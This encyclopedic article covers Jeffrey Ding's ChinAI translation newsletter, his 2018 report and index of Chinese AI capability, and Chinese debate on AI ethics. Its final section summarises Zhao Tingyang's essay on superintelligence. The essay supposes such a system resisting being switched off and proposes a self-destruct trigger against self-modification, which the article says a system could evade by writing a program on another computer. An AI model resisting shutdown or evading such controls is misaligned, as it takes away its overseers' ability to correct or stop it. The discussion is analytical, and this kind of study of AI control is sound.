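# The ChinAI Newsletter's first two years, 2018 to 2019

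## How the newsletter began and what it translated

ChinAI is a newsletter of English translations of Chinese writing on artificial intelligence. Jeffrey Ding started it in early 2018, while a graduate student in international relations at the University of Oxford, and was still publishing it in 2026. Most issues centre on one Chinese text, such as a magazine profile, a government white paper, an investor's essay or a newspaper column. Ding adds a few paragraphs on why he thinks the text matters.

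In 2018 Ding worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects and the risks to its survival. A group within the institute, the Governance of AI Program, studied the politics of AI, including how governments and companies might compete over the technology and control it. In McKinsey Global Institute's *Forward Thinking on China and artificial intelligence with Jeffrey Ding*, Ding recalled that the group was just starting up and looking for interns, preferably ones who knew some Chinese. Ding was born in Shanghai and moved to Iowa City at the age of three. He attended a Chinese school there for three hours every weekend and later majored in Chinese at the University of Iowa. By the spring of 2018 he was the program's China lead.

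Much of the foreign interest in Chinese AI at the time stemmed from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in July 2017. Under the plan, China was to draw level with the leading countries by 2020, with its core AI industry producing RMB 150 billion a year. By 2025 it was to achieve breakthroughs in selected fields of AI and make the technology a main driver of economic change, with the core industry's yearly output reaching RMB 400 billion. By 2030 it was to be the world's foremost centre of AI innovation, with a yearly output of RMB 1 trillion. English summaries could be vague about these dates. The introduction to the Future of Life Institute's *China's AI Superpower Dream with Jeffrey Ding* (2019) describes China as building an industry worth nearly US$150 billion "in the next few years", but that sum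 matches the 2030 target.

Ding's first task at the program was a report on China's AI strategy, which came out in March 2018 as *Deciphering China's AI Dream*. While researching it, he kept finding Chinese texts that few Western analysts had read. One was a 500-page book on AI strategy by the internet company Tencent and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. He translated chapters and emailed them to colleagues, who liked them. The emails became weekly and then turned into a newsletter. Its tenth issue dates from May 2018, according to ChinAI's *A 10,000-character treatise on China's Palantir?* (2026), so if it was weekly from the start, the first issue probably came out in about March.

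### How an issue was made

The early issues were short and informal. Ding typically greeted his readers, introduced one or two translations in a few bullet points, linked to other people's work on China and AI, and asked for comments. He put the full translation in a Google Doc, which began with the original's author, date and source, a link to the Chinese text, and a warning that anyone with the link could see the comments. Readers who knew Chinese could check a sentence against the original and object in a comment. On later documents, such as his translation of Zhang in *Midfield contest between large models*, Ding labelled the translations "informal and unofficial". When he thought a text especially important, he gave it the whole issue, as he did with a philosopher's essay on superintelligence in *The Bostrom of China?*.

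Many of the texts came from the Chinese technology press. In a summary of the newsletter's first year, which the news site TechNode republished, Ding named Xinzhiyuan, Leiphone and Jiqizhixin among his regular sources. He thought many such outlets were outpacing their Western counterparts in content and scale. They covered matters that seldom reached English readers, such as which department of a company controlled which data, or who supplied the police.

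Ding did nearly all the work himself, including translations that ran to 10,000 words some weeks, until he developed severe neck pain in 2018. In ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), the 73rd issue, he wrote that the pain had made him realize he needed a community of contributors, whom he now paid out of subscriptions. For that issue, an anonymous contributor attended the conference and wrote up the speeches, and Ding added comments. By then he was describing the translations as "(sometimes) weekly". He had published 48 issues by 10 April 2019, according to The China Project's *Hype and reality in Chinese artificial intelligence* (2019), and published only 25 more in the next seven months.

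To raise money, Ding used what he called a "Guardian/Wikipedia-style tipping model". Everyone received the same issues, and readers who could afford to pay supported access for the rest. The only extra for paying readers was a library document with the translations sorted by category. The readership was small but grew quickly for a student's side project. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, said in its biography of Ding for a June 2019 hearing that the newsletter had more than 4,000 subscribers. In November 2019, ChinAI had just passed 100 paying readers.

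### The language asymmetry

Ding justified the newsletter by pointing to what he called a language asymmetry. Most Chinese AI researchers read English, and Chinese outlets translated and analysed important Western work within a day or two. His examples were a report on the malicious use of AI, any breakthrough at the laboratories DeepMind and OpenAI, and an opinion piece by the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li. Hardly anyone translated and analysed Chinese work for English speakers, so they saw only the part of the field that was in English, while Chinese readers had a fairly full view.

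In *Jeff Ding on China, its AI dream, and what we get wrong* (Wiblin and Harris, 2020), Ding compared following Chinese AI through the foreign press to following Silicon Valley through the German magazine *Der Spiegel*. Even if the magazine had a few good correspondents there, he said, people would read the American press instead. About 60 per cent of his reading on Chinese AI was in Mandarin.

The asymmetry is hard to dispute, though Ding argued it from examples and never counted translations in each direction. He also made the stronger claim that ignorance of Chinese sources was one reason Western observers kept overrating Chinese AI. That is harder to establish because there were other causes too. Ding himself named two, sensational journalism and interest groups with something to gain from a Chinese threat.

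In 2021 Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, said that Chinese citizens were more optimistic about AI than Americans. His evidence was thin, since he had never been to China and relied on what visitors told him. Ding responded in ChinAI's *Artificial Challenged Intelligence* without saying that Work was wrong. A 2019 poll gave Work some support, as only 9 per cent of Chinese respondents expected intelligent machines mostly to cause harm. But the pollsters had left out Xinjiang and Tibet, and a fifth of the Chinese sample had answered "don't know". Ding suggested reading what Chinese people wrote about AI, and ran a translation of a humour blogger who made fun of AI's failures and had more than 30 million followers.

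### Surveillance in Xinjiang

Two consecutive issues in the spring of 2018 covered companies that sold AI to the Chinese police. Issue 10 was about MiningLamp, a data-analysis firm nicknamed "China's Palantir" after the American company that supplies software to intelligence agencies. Issue 11 was about Xinjiang, the north-western region where the state was building a dense surveillance system to monitor the Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

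A security expo in Urumqi, the capital of Xinjiang, in August 2017 also served as a fair for anti-terrorism equipment. The regional Public Security Department hosted a forum there on the use of AI and video data in policing. Ding wrote in *Companies involved in expanding China's public security apparatus in Xinjiang* that the facial recognition company Megvii, then valued at $1 billion, attracted attention at the expo and had apparently become an official technical support unit of a police video laboratory in the region. The chip maker Bitmain, better known for bitcoin mining, also hoped to contribute to what the Chinese articles called Xinjiang's "long-term peace and stability". Another translation linked the expo to the Silk Road Economic Belt, China's programme of trade and construction across Asia, and presented it as a way to export the equipment to Central Asia.

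For English readers, this tied a specific, well-funded startup to a specific police body. The information came from articles already public in Chinese, but most of it was promotional, and a company at a trade fair has reason to exaggerate its technology and its closeness to the government. Ding admitted that it was hard to tell what happens at such events and referred readers to Privacy International, a campaign group whose staff attend them. In his first-year summary, he added that the accuracy of facial recognition, the price of cameras and the supply of computing power limited continuous real-time tracking of people. The central point about Megvii held up. In October 2019, the US Commerce Department put Megvii and its rival SenseTime on its Entity List, which restricts what American firms may sell them, over their role in repression in Xinjiang.

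### Inside the technology companies

In 2018, English-language media ran headlines about Chinese technology giants outspending Silicon Valley on AI. Ding looked for Chinese writers who had examined how the companies were spending the money. The most revealing text he found was an essay on Tencent by Li Guofei, who was respected among Chinese investors and had interviewed people inside the company.

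Li wrote that Tencent's customer data was scattered across departments that treated it as "private property". The team that built the advertising algorithms for WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, belonged to a different department from WeChat and had no access to the WeChat team's data. As a result, Li wrote, the algorithms still gave only a very imprecise profile of users, and the engineers who worked solely on improving them were "pitifully few". This account contrasts with the common argument that Tencent must have a great deal of data, and therefore strong AI, because most of China uses WeChat.

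The essay undermined the middle step of the argument, since data that a company's engineers cannot reach cannot improve their models. It was one investor's account of one company and relied on unnamed insiders, but other Chinese practitioners told similar stories. In *A Chinese AI Winter on the Horizon*, published by ChinaTalk, another newsletter that ran translations, an AI engineer recalled a project to detect faults at a tyre factory in Zhejiang. The workers sent to climb the piles of tyres and record the defects sometimes got tired in the heat and made up the numbers.

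An article on Huxiu, a Chinese platform for technology news and commentary, claimed in its headline that only Baidu and Huawei were "really doing AI". To qualify, a company had to produce the foundations on which others build, namely chips and deep learning frameworks (the software libraries engineers use to write and train models). By that standard, the four giants, Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei, had encouraged an industry with many applications and little foundational technology. The headline overstates the case, since a company that makes a good speech recogniser on someone else's framework is doing AI by most people's standards. Ding was still covering the question of who makes the foundations in June 2026, when issue 361 discussed CANN, Huawei's software for programming its own AI chips, and what it could do for China's independence in computing.

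Ding also used translations to question whether an AI industry has a nationality. His example was Microsoft Research Asia, the American company's laboratory in Beijing. He translated *The Whampoa Academy of China's Internet* (Wang, 2016), a magazine profile whose title compares the laboratory to the military academy that trained commanders for both sides of China's civil war. Bill Gates had the computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee set up the laboratory in 1998 with $80 million and six initial staff. Lee recruited Chinese scientists who had made careers in the United States, and they trained young PhDs from Chinese universities, whose papers often needed dozens of revisions. The laboratory placed its first paper at SIGGRAPH, the leading conference on computer graphics, in 2000. By 2005 it had nine there, about a tenth of the papers accepted.

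The laboratory's former staff spread through Chinese industry. Wang lists the presidents of Baidu and Xiaomi, the chief executive of the software company Kingsoft and the founder of Alibaba's cloud business. Ding quoted a count of more than 4,800 Chinese interns, over 500 of whom had gone on to large Chinese technology companies. He concluded that an analyst who sorts laboratories and people into "American" and "Chinese" will miss much of how China's AI industry came about. Wang's article supports this well for the industry's origins, even though she interviewed the laboratory's founders, who had reason to remember it fondly. The support is weaker for 2018, because by Wang's account the laboratory was already becoming less attractive to graduates by 2010, as Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent grew.

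### The social credit blacklists

In the summer of 2019, Ding published *A Backlash to Social Credit Blacklists?*, which contained two Chinese articles he had translated with Ryan Soh, a stock market analyst and first-time contributor. Both concerned a teacher in Shandong province who was put on a social credit blacklist for beating pupils with textbooks. In one, a commentator in the *Qianjiang Evening News* objected that such blacklists could not solve every social problem, and people.cn, a state news site, reposted the column. The other, from the Shanghai outlet The Paper, explained how the blacklists worked in practice. The articles gave a different picture from Western reports, which often described China's social credit system as a single score that a computer works out for every citizen.

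The two articles described a set of separate lists and records under one confusing name, including the national and provincial social credit schemes, the central bank's credit records and the courts' blacklists of people they deemed untrustworthy. Even the newspaper's commentator seemed unsure how these fitted together. Neither article mentioned algorithms. Shazeda Ahmed, a doctoral student at Berkeley who checked Ding's analysis, had seen a few vague official references to adding big data and AI, but the applications she had found so far were "limited and fragmented".

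Ding expected the openness of the criticism to surprise his readers. It showed that a Chinese newspaper could publicly attack the overuse of blacklists, though it was not evidence that many people agreed. Ding later added notes to the issue citing contrary evidence from Genia Kostka's survey of 2,209 people across China, in which 80 per cent approved of social credit systems, 19 per cent were neutral and 1 per cent disapproved.

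### What the method could miss

Ding told the McKinsey Global Institute that he usually translated something he had really enjoyed reading that week, so ChinAI showed readers the parts of Chinese AI that interested him rather than a representative sample. He took several steps to rely less on his own taste. Besides bringing in contributors, he began in 2019 to ask outside specialists to act as editors. For the social credit issue, Jeremy Daum, a scholar of Chinese law at Yale, also looked over the translations and pointed Ding to the article in The Paper. Later, Ding let readers choose among articles from his usual sources. In issues such as ChinAI's *Around the Horn (21st episode)*, he previews ten recent articles and subscribers vote on which he should translate next, with paying readers' votes counting "a little more".

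The technology press has its own bias, since many of its stories begin with a company that wants attention. Ding's commentary was the main safeguard against this. At the 2019 Beijing conference, for instance, the head of a new state-backed institute claimed credit for the world's largest object-detection dataset. Ding told readers that the paper behind the dataset was Megvii's, and that he could not tell what the institute had contributed beyond perhaps some funding.

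Censorship was a harder limit, because no choice of articles or editors could recover what nobody was able to print. Ding acknowledged to Wiblin and Harris that Chinese writers discussed many risks of AI but not the ethics of using facial recognition disproportionately against ethnic minorities. The newsletter could therefore show Megvii advertising in Xinjiang, but not a Chinese debate about whether Megvii should be there. Ding responded by linking to the work of foreign correspondents, who he said got stories that censored media could not carry. The social credit issue pointed readers to a *Financial Times* column by Yuan Yang, who had gone to Xinjiang and met a shopkeeper who blamed the cameras for his loss of customers.

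Accuracy was less of a worry. Ding joked to Wiblin and Harris that his fluency consisted of putting text into Google Translate and correcting it afterwards, but the corrections mattered. ChinAI's *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, from 2024, includes a column by a professional translator who had tested Google Translate and ChatGPT on the academic phrase "limited evidence". Both produced Chinese suggesting that the evidence existed but had some limits, when the phrase meant there was too little evidence to support the conclusion.

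### DigiChina

DigiChina, a larger and more formal project at the Washington think tank New America, also translated Chinese texts on digital policy, but it was produced by a team of researchers who worked mainly on official documents. Tai, Jonkhout and Webster (2019), in *DigiChina Digest*, list about a month of its output: a full translation of China's main standard on personal information, a timeline of the country's data rules, and part of a CAICT white paper on AI security, with commentary from eight experts. Its funding came through a partnership with an AI ethics initiative of the MIT Media Lab and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center.

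Readers could learn more about the Chinese state's decisions from DigiChina, and more from ChinAI about what people in the industry thought of each other. The two also shared work. In 2018 Tan Tieniu, a professor of computer vision, lectured on AI to the standing committee of China's legislature. ChinAI first published part of the lecture. The translators then finished translating it, and DigiChina edited and published the full text as Tan (2018), in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*. For New America, Ding also translated a Chinese government white paper on AI standards. DigiChina has since moved to Stanford University.

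### After 2019

The Governance of AI Program became the Centre for the Governance of AI, left Oxford in 2021 and is now an independent nonprofit. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024. Ding became an assistant professor of political science at George Washington University and took the newsletter with him. His web page lists more than 17,000 subscribers, and Reletter's directory entry for the *ChinAI Newsletter* puts the number who pay in the hundreds. He has not tried very hard to expand it. In the 2024 issue on translation, Ding mentioned a lull in paid subscriptions and compared his work to the soup noodles at a small shop that the locals swear by.

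The format has hardly changed. *Around the Horn (26th episode)*, from mid-2026, was issue 365, and Leiphone is still among the newsletter's sources. In March 2026 Ding returned to the subject of issue 10 with a long Leiphone article on the Chinese companies that want to be Palantir. They remained far behind Palantir, partly for a reason familiar from the 2018 Tencent essay. A vice president of MiningLamp told Leiphone that his staff must first work out how a Chinese client's old data systems were put together.

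## The March 2018 report on China's AI strategy

In *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Ding disputed four common beliefs about Chinese AI: that China's planning for it began with the 2017 plan, that the central government ran the whole effort, that China was winning an AI arms race against the United States, and that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics and safety. His evidence on planning and central control came from Chinese policy documents, some of which he translated himself, and from the work of other China specialists. To check whether China was winning, he built an index of national AI capability, on which China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33.

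### Plans before the 2017 plan

By July 2017 the Chinese government had already included AI in several national plans. A robotics plan of April 2016 aimed for 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020. A 2016 plan for strategic industries ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks. A three-year AI plan under Internet Plus, a 2015 programme to spread internet technology through the economy, set a goal of a market worth "hundreds of billions" of RMB. In February 2017 the government added AI to its list of "megaprojects", which bring large research grants. It had also used megaprojects in its 2006 science plan.

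Cities and companies had also moved into AI before the 2017 plan. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the plan. Ding later pointed out to the McKinsey Global Institute that two of China's leading facial recognition companies, Megvii and YITU, were founded in 2011 and 2012. That was years before DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory a "Sputnik moment" for Chinese officials.

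These dates show that planning began before 2017, but most of the earlier plans were only a year or two old, and some gave AI a minor place. In the plan for strategic industries, AI came behind rural broadband and better television networks. Ding accepted that the 2017 plan made AI a national priority in its own right.

### Ministries and provinces

Ding found signs that ministries were competing for control of AI policy. The 2016 three-year plan made four agencies responsible for promoting the industry: the economic planning commission, the science ministry, the industry ministry and the internet regulator. The 2017 plan put a new implementation office under the science ministry and left out the other three. USITO, a Beijing trade association for American technology companies, reported in *China Launches Implementation of National AI Development Plan* that the office, set up that November,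 was to work with fifteen ministries and departments. In December the industry ministry issued its own three-year action plan. Triolo and Kania translated it into English in *Chinese Government Outlines AI Ambitions Through 2020*.

Such quarrels had a precedent in the 2006 science plan. About 2,000 officials, researchers and managers took part in drafting it, and in 2004 prominent Chinese scientists attacked the draft in a special issue of *Nature*. The evidence of a quarrel over AI was more circumstantial, because Ding inferred the rivalry largely from which ministries each document named. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* offers a more mundane explanation for the science ministry's lead, which is that it had run the earlier research programmes and controlled most of the central government's research funding. Later events fit Ding's reading better. The science ministry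 had already begun choosing companies to lead in particular fields when the industry ministry announced its own scheme, with up to three companies in each of 17 areas, as reported in the South China Morning Post's *China to boost its 'national team'*.

Provincial governments also had their own ambitions and were not simply carrying out their shares of a central plan. In his June 2019 testimony, *China's Current Capabilities, Policies, and Industrial Ecosystem in AI*, Ding reported that 15 of China's 31 provincial-level governments had issued AI plans within a year of the national one. Their combined targets for 2020 were nearly triple the national target.

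The researcher Matt Sheehan explained why they might do so in *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), published by MacroPolo, a think tank on China's economy. He called the 2017 plan a "wish list". Its headline goals take up about 530 words in English, while the list of technologies the government would like runs to more than 6,700. Local officials compete for promotion, so they look for items on the list that they can deliver. One economic zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund and offered each company that moved there 5 million yuan in research subsidies. Sheehan expected tens of billions of dollars in waste and corruption.

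His account supports Ding's case against a single master plan, but it also suggests that Beijing had a good deal of influence. Mayors chose their own projects, but they chose AI because the State Council had told them it mattered. Governments at all levels also set up alliances of companies and universities to coordinate the work. The number of these alliances doubled after 2017, reaching 190 in 2019, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

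Ding told the Future of Life Institute in August 2019 that he had "probably overemphasized" government policies compared with what was happening locally. In the McKinsey interview, he said that local and provincial governments accounted for more than half of China's public spending on science and technology. His examples were Hefei, which built a cluster of speech recognition companies around iFlytek and a local university, and Hangzhou, which gave AI startups tax credits and subsidized cloud computing.

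### The national team

In November 2017 the science ministry asked four companies to build "open innovation platforms", through which smaller firms could use their data and software. It assigned autonomous driving to Baidu, smart cities to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to iFlytek. In *China recruits Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent to AI 'national team'*, Meng and Dai described the four companies as the first national champions in AI. SenseTime joined in 2018 for computer vision, and by August 2019 there were 15 platforms, according to DigiChina's *Drafting China's National AI Team for Governance* (2019).

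The companies had to do research, share data and open-source software, support small businesses, and report to the ministry every year. In return, the government gave Baidu places to test its cars, Tencent access to public medical data, iFlytek access to the courts, and SenseTime access to surveillance systems.

Ding worried that official endorsements might weaken competition. But DigiChina found that many of the companies were competing in each other's assigned fields, and judged that they would probably have built such platforms without central planning. Sheehan likewise thought the title mostly recognized companies that were already ahead. Ding contrasted the team with the older Chinese model of the national champion, a company that the government more or less builds from scratch. Baidu and Tencent were already rich and did not need subsidies to survive.

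The state had other ways to influence technology companies. More than 35 had set up Communist Party committees, and regulators had discussed taking 1 per cent stakes in the largest ones, along with board seats. Ding doubted that this gave the state day-to-day control, because companies that large are very hard to micromanage.

### The four drivers

To compare China with the United States, Ding divided what a country needs for AI into four "drivers": hardware, data, research and algorithms, and a commercial AI sector.

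China was weakest in hardware. Its chip makers met less than 13 per cent of the country's demand for integrated circuits, and it relied on foreign companies for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips best suited to training AI models. The government had raised more than $20 billion for a national chip fund and encouraged companies to buy foreign chip makers. Such purchases were getting harder, and in September 2017 the White House stopped a Chinese state-backed fund from buying an American chip maker. Ding thought catching up could take a long time, "if it happens at all".

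Data was China's one clear advantage. The country had a huge population that eagerly adopted new technology, and its government kept out foreign rivals such as Facebook and Google. A 2017 cybersecurity law also restricted foreign firms from moving Chinese customers' data abroad. Ding thought the same barriers made it harder for Chinese companies to pool data with the rest of the world. He also doubted that weak privacy rules would keep helping them. In January 2018 the government issued a standard on personal information that Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, considered more onerous than the European Union's data protection law.

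China produced a great deal of research, but other scientists cited it less often than American or British work. By 2014, China had overtaken the United States in the number of articles on deep learning. But only a quarter of its AI researchers had more than ten years' experience, compared with nearly half of those in the United States. A state programme recruited 1,510 scientists to China between 2009 and 2011, though several studies found that the best Chinese scientists abroad tended to stay there.

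The commercial sector was growing quickly from a smaller base. American companies made 66 of the 79 acquisitions of AI companies between 2012 and July 2017, while Baidu made the only three by Chinese companies. Local governments and state-owned companies had set up 911 investment funds that mixed public and private money, but none had yet successfully cashed out of an investment.

### The AI Potential Index

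Ding combined the drivers in what he called the AI Potential Index (AIPI), an estimate of a country's share of the world's AI capability. A score of 100 would mean that one country had complete control of the technology. For each driver he collected between one and three measures:

| Driver | Measure (share of world total) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production, 2015 | 4% | 50% |
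| Hardware | Funding of makers of FPGAs (reprogrammable chips), 2017 | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| Data | Mobile phone users, 2016 | 20.0% | 5.5% |
| Research and algorithms | AI experts | 13.1% | 26.2% |
| Research and algorithms | Presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference, 2015 | 20.5% | 48.4% |
| Commercial sector | AI companies, 2017 | 23% | 42% |
| Commercial sector | Investment in AI companies, 2012–2016 | 6.6% | 43.4% |
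| Commercial sector | Equity funding of AI startups, 2017 | 48% | 38% |

He averaged the measures within each driver and then averaged the four results, giving every driver the same weight:

China: (5.8 + 20 + 16.8 + 25.9) / 4 = 17

United States: (46.2 + 5.5 + 37.3 + 41.1) / 4 = 33

Equal weights were open to challenge. Qi Lu, then Baidu's chief operating officer, argued that data mattered most in the end and that China was therefore in the best position. Ding used the index to calculate how much more data would have to matter for the two countries to tie. He multiplied each country's data score by a factor x and divided its other three scores by x. Those three add up to 48.5 for China and 124.6 for the United States, so the scores are equal when:

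20x + 48.5/x = 5.5x + 124.6/x

This simplifies to 14.5x = 76.1/x, which gives x² = 5.25 and x = 2.29. The calculation multiplies data by x and divides everything else by x, so data ends up with x², or 5.25, times the weight of each other driver. Ding wrote "over four times", apparently because he rounded 2.29 down to 2 before squaring it. The exact figure makes Lu's position harder to defend, because data would have to account for about 64 per cent of the index instead of 25 per cent.

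### How well the index holds up

The data measure is the crudest. Its figure for the United States, 416.7 million, is larger than the country's population, so it must count phone subscriptions, not people. Ding called the measure "very raw" in 2019, and in the McKinsey interview he said that data is "always application-specific", so having the most phone users does not help a country build autonomous vehicles.

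In MacroPolo's *Much Ado About Data* (2019), which Ding recommended, Sheehan split data into quantity, depth, quality, diversity and access. China did better on depth, because its apps record more of what people do offline, and on access to data from public spaces. The United States did better on quality and diversity. Even China's lead on quantity was doubtful, since Facebook had 2.3 billion users worldwide and WeChat had 1.1 billion. If anything, counting phones probably overstated China's advantage in data.

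Half of the hardware score rests on the funding of two FPGA companies in each country. Without that measure, China still scores about 17 and the United States about 33. A bigger weakness is that the index has no separate measure for GPUs, although Ding considered them the best chips for training. Four of the ten leading American chip makers specialized in GPUs, compared with none of the ten leading Chinese ones.

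The count of AI experts has problems too. It came from a Chinese report that looked at employees of AI companies, while other studies counted LinkedIn profiles or conference paper authors. In *What People Get Wrong About China and Artificial Intelligence* (Vanian, 2019), Ding said that there was no standard way to count AI workers and that some Chinese workers who claimed expertise might hold only technical certificates.

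The choice of investment figures affects the scores most. For 2012 to 2016, Ding used an estimate of $2.6 billion for China and $17.2 billion for the United States. He also cited a report by Tencent's research institute and the data company IT Juzi that gave figures of $9.6 billion for China and $14.8 billion for the United States, or 33.2 and 51.1 per cent of the world total, though the period it covered is unclear. If those shares replace the original ones, China scores about 19 and the United States still scores about 33.

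Startup funding was even less stable. China's share of the world total rose from 11.3 per cent in 2016 to 48 per cent in 2017. Using the 2016 share would have lowered China's score by three points, or about a fifth, to 14.

None of these changes brings China close to the United States. A separate comparison by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, used six categories and also put the United States first and China second. The evidence that China was well behind in early 2018 is therefore much better than the evidence that it was exactly half as capable. Ding presented the index as a "first cut" and told readers to pay more attention to relative sizes than to specific numbers. He warned that factors such as exceptional talent and data quality were impossible to quantify, and that his conference figures stopped in 2015. AI experts also disagreed about how much each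 driver mattered.

The index also dates from March 2018. Rogelberg (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reported that China had nearly closed the gap in model performance by April 2026. Ding had meanwhile changed what he measured. In his Senate testimony, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) argued for judging a country by how well it spreads new technology through its economy as well as by what it invents.

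A score showing that China was not ahead could not establish whether there was an arms race. In his report, Ding partly accepted the idea of a race, but he noted that China might define "winning" differently and that the two industries depended on each other. For example, the South African company Naspers owned a third of Tencent, and American investors' deals with Chinese AI startups rose from 5 in 2016 to 20 in 2017.

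By 2019 he rejected the term outright. He told the Future of Life Institute that Britain and France could count each other's ironclad warships in the nineteenth century, but that AI offered nothing similar to count. Competition was still real, however, and DigiChina's *China's 'New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan'* (2017), a translation of the 2017 plan, includes the aim to "build China's first-mover advantage".

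### Economic and military aims

Ding concluded that China's main and most immediate reason for developing AI was economic. The consultancy PwC had forecast that AI could raise China's GDP by as much as 26 per cent, more than any other country's, and China needed higher productivity to keep growing as its population aged. The plans are better evidence of what China's leaders wanted than the forecast is, because they set output targets for industry and return repeatedly to manufacturing, where China hoped to move into more valuable products.

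Ding was more cautious about the military. Chinese officers were clearly interested in AI, and in April 2016 military thinkers held a workshop on what AlphaGo's victory meant for command and decision-making. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the military's science and technology commission, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". But Ding found little material evidence of military AI, and most of the Chinese academic writing on it was abstract or discussed American research. He thought the most immediate uses, such as drone swarms and smarter missiles, could serve limited and defensive aims, including protecting China's nuclear deterrent.

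A report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) was less reassuring. It found that most of China's leaders considered greater military use of AI inevitable and were pursuing it aggressively, even though some worried about an arms race. It added that China was already exporting armed autonomous platforms. Ding had acknowledged that his own reading had a weak point, because armed forces do not publish their most sensitive projects. The scarcity of public evidence was therefore more a reason for uncertainty than for reassurance.

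### Reception

Axios' *Chinese AI is half as good as U.S. capability, report says* (2018) called the report a "must-read", but "half as good" misdescribes the index's result. Ding had estimated each country's share of the world's people, companies, chips and money, so a country could score half as much as another even if its researchers were just as good. Axios also wrote that the United States led on every measure except the volume of data, but China was ahead in startup funding for 2017.

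The publisher's page for *Deciphering China's AI Dream* lists further coverage in *MIT Technology Review*, Bloomberg and the *South China Morning Post*. In *Fortune*, Vanian presented Ding's view as a counterpoint to the belief in a new Cold War over AI. Neither Vanian nor Axios examined how Ding arrived at his numbers. Ding's later remarks about phone users and local government were more critical than either article.

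Ding's description of social credit also needed correcting. Citing a *Wired* article, he had written that the planned system would constantly monitor every Chinese citizen and rank each one's trustworthiness, though he noted that national implementation was still at an early stage. The articles he translated for ChinAI in the summer of 2019 contradicted this description.

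## Chinese writing on AI ethics and the Beijing AI Principles

Ding's 2018 report also disputed the belief that hardly anyone in China discussed AI ethics and safety. Many Americans still hold this belief. According to the notes for *Nathan Goes to China*, a 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, about half of American arguments over AI policy end when someone objects that China does not care about safety, though the figure is rhetorical.

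### The evidence in 2018

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held a conference at Asilomar in California, where researchers agreed on a set of principles for beneficial AI. Ding noted in *Deciphering China's AI Dream* that only one of the more than 150 attendees, Andrew Ng of Baidu, worked at a Chinese institution. Ng had left Baidu by the time Ding wrote. The institute's AI safety grants had supported 37 researchers, none at a Chinese institution. It had also organized an open letter calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. Of the 3,462 AI and robotics researchers who signed, three were at a Chinese institution, the Chinese University of Hong Kong.

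Ding concluded that China had little contact with Western institutions on AI safety. The numbers support that, but they all come from one American organization's activities and are weak evidence of what people were discussing in Chinese.

His main evidence on the other side was a November 2017 book on AI strategy by Tencent's research institute and CAICT. One chapter discussed the Asilomar principles in detail and called for "strong regulations" and "controlling spells" for AI. The second phrase probably alludes to the spell that tightens the Monkey King's headband in the novel *Journey to the West*.

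CAICT launched the book at a seminar on AI and the law, where the speakers disagreed. Shen Weixing, dean of the law school at Tsinghua University, thought people should embrace AI rather than worry about it too much. Li Guobin, head of a Beijing institute for communication law, wanted scholars to address the legal problems early. Chinese researchers were also helping to translate ethical guidelines from the IEEE, an international association of engineers. In 2018 China's national AI association appointed the roboticist Chen Xiaoping to set up an ethics committee and draft guidelines, according to Xinhua's *China addresses building ethical AI* (2019).

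Some of this interest was strategic. The Tencent book called for China to go from "being a follower to being a leader" in AI legislation and ethics. Ding saw a similar ambition in technical standards. In 2018 a senior director at Huawei became chair of a new international committee on AI standards, which was to hold its first meeting in Beijing. China had to fight for both the chair and the venue.

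A book, a seminar and a translation project disprove the claim that there was no discussion, but they do not show that the discussion was widespread. In its 2017 plan, the government had promised a first set of AI laws, ethical norms and ways of assessing security by 2025, but it gave no further details.

### Zhao Tingyang on superintelligence

Around June 2018, Ding devoted issue 14 to an essay by Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Ding had not heard of Zhao until a friend sent him the essay, but a professor of political philosophy told him that Zhao was very influential in China.

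Zhao had four near-term worries. One was how a self-driving car should act when every option would hurt someone. He distinguished this from the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a bystander can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. He also expected AI to cause unemployment, and argued that Marx had failed to predict high technology. His other worries were that people would become alienated from each other and that countries would build AI weapons.

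Western writers had raised most of these concerns too, but the long-term part of the essay was more unusual. Zhao believed that superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) was a threat to humanity's existence, and he set out conditions for making it safe.

He first wanted an almost unlimited supply of energy, for instance from extremely efficient solar power, so that people and machines would not have to compete for it. But a superintelligent system could still clash with people over land, raw materials or their ability to switch it off.

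Zhao also proposed a kind of bomb inside the system that would destroy it if it tried to change its own programming. The designers would have to define which changes counted, because a system that learns is always changing in some way. They would also need a trigger that the system could not disable. Even then, the system might write a new program on another computer without altering its own. The bomb would therefore work less well against the systems Zhao was worried about, which were at least as clever as their designers.

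Zhao's last condition was a political order covering the whole world, which he had developed from *tianxia*, or "all-under-heaven", an ancient Chinese idea he had long advocated. Rival states may refuse to limit their own AI for fear of falling behind, and such an order would address this problem, which the other two conditions leave open. But states would have to overcome their rivalry to create it, and they might well build superintelligence first.

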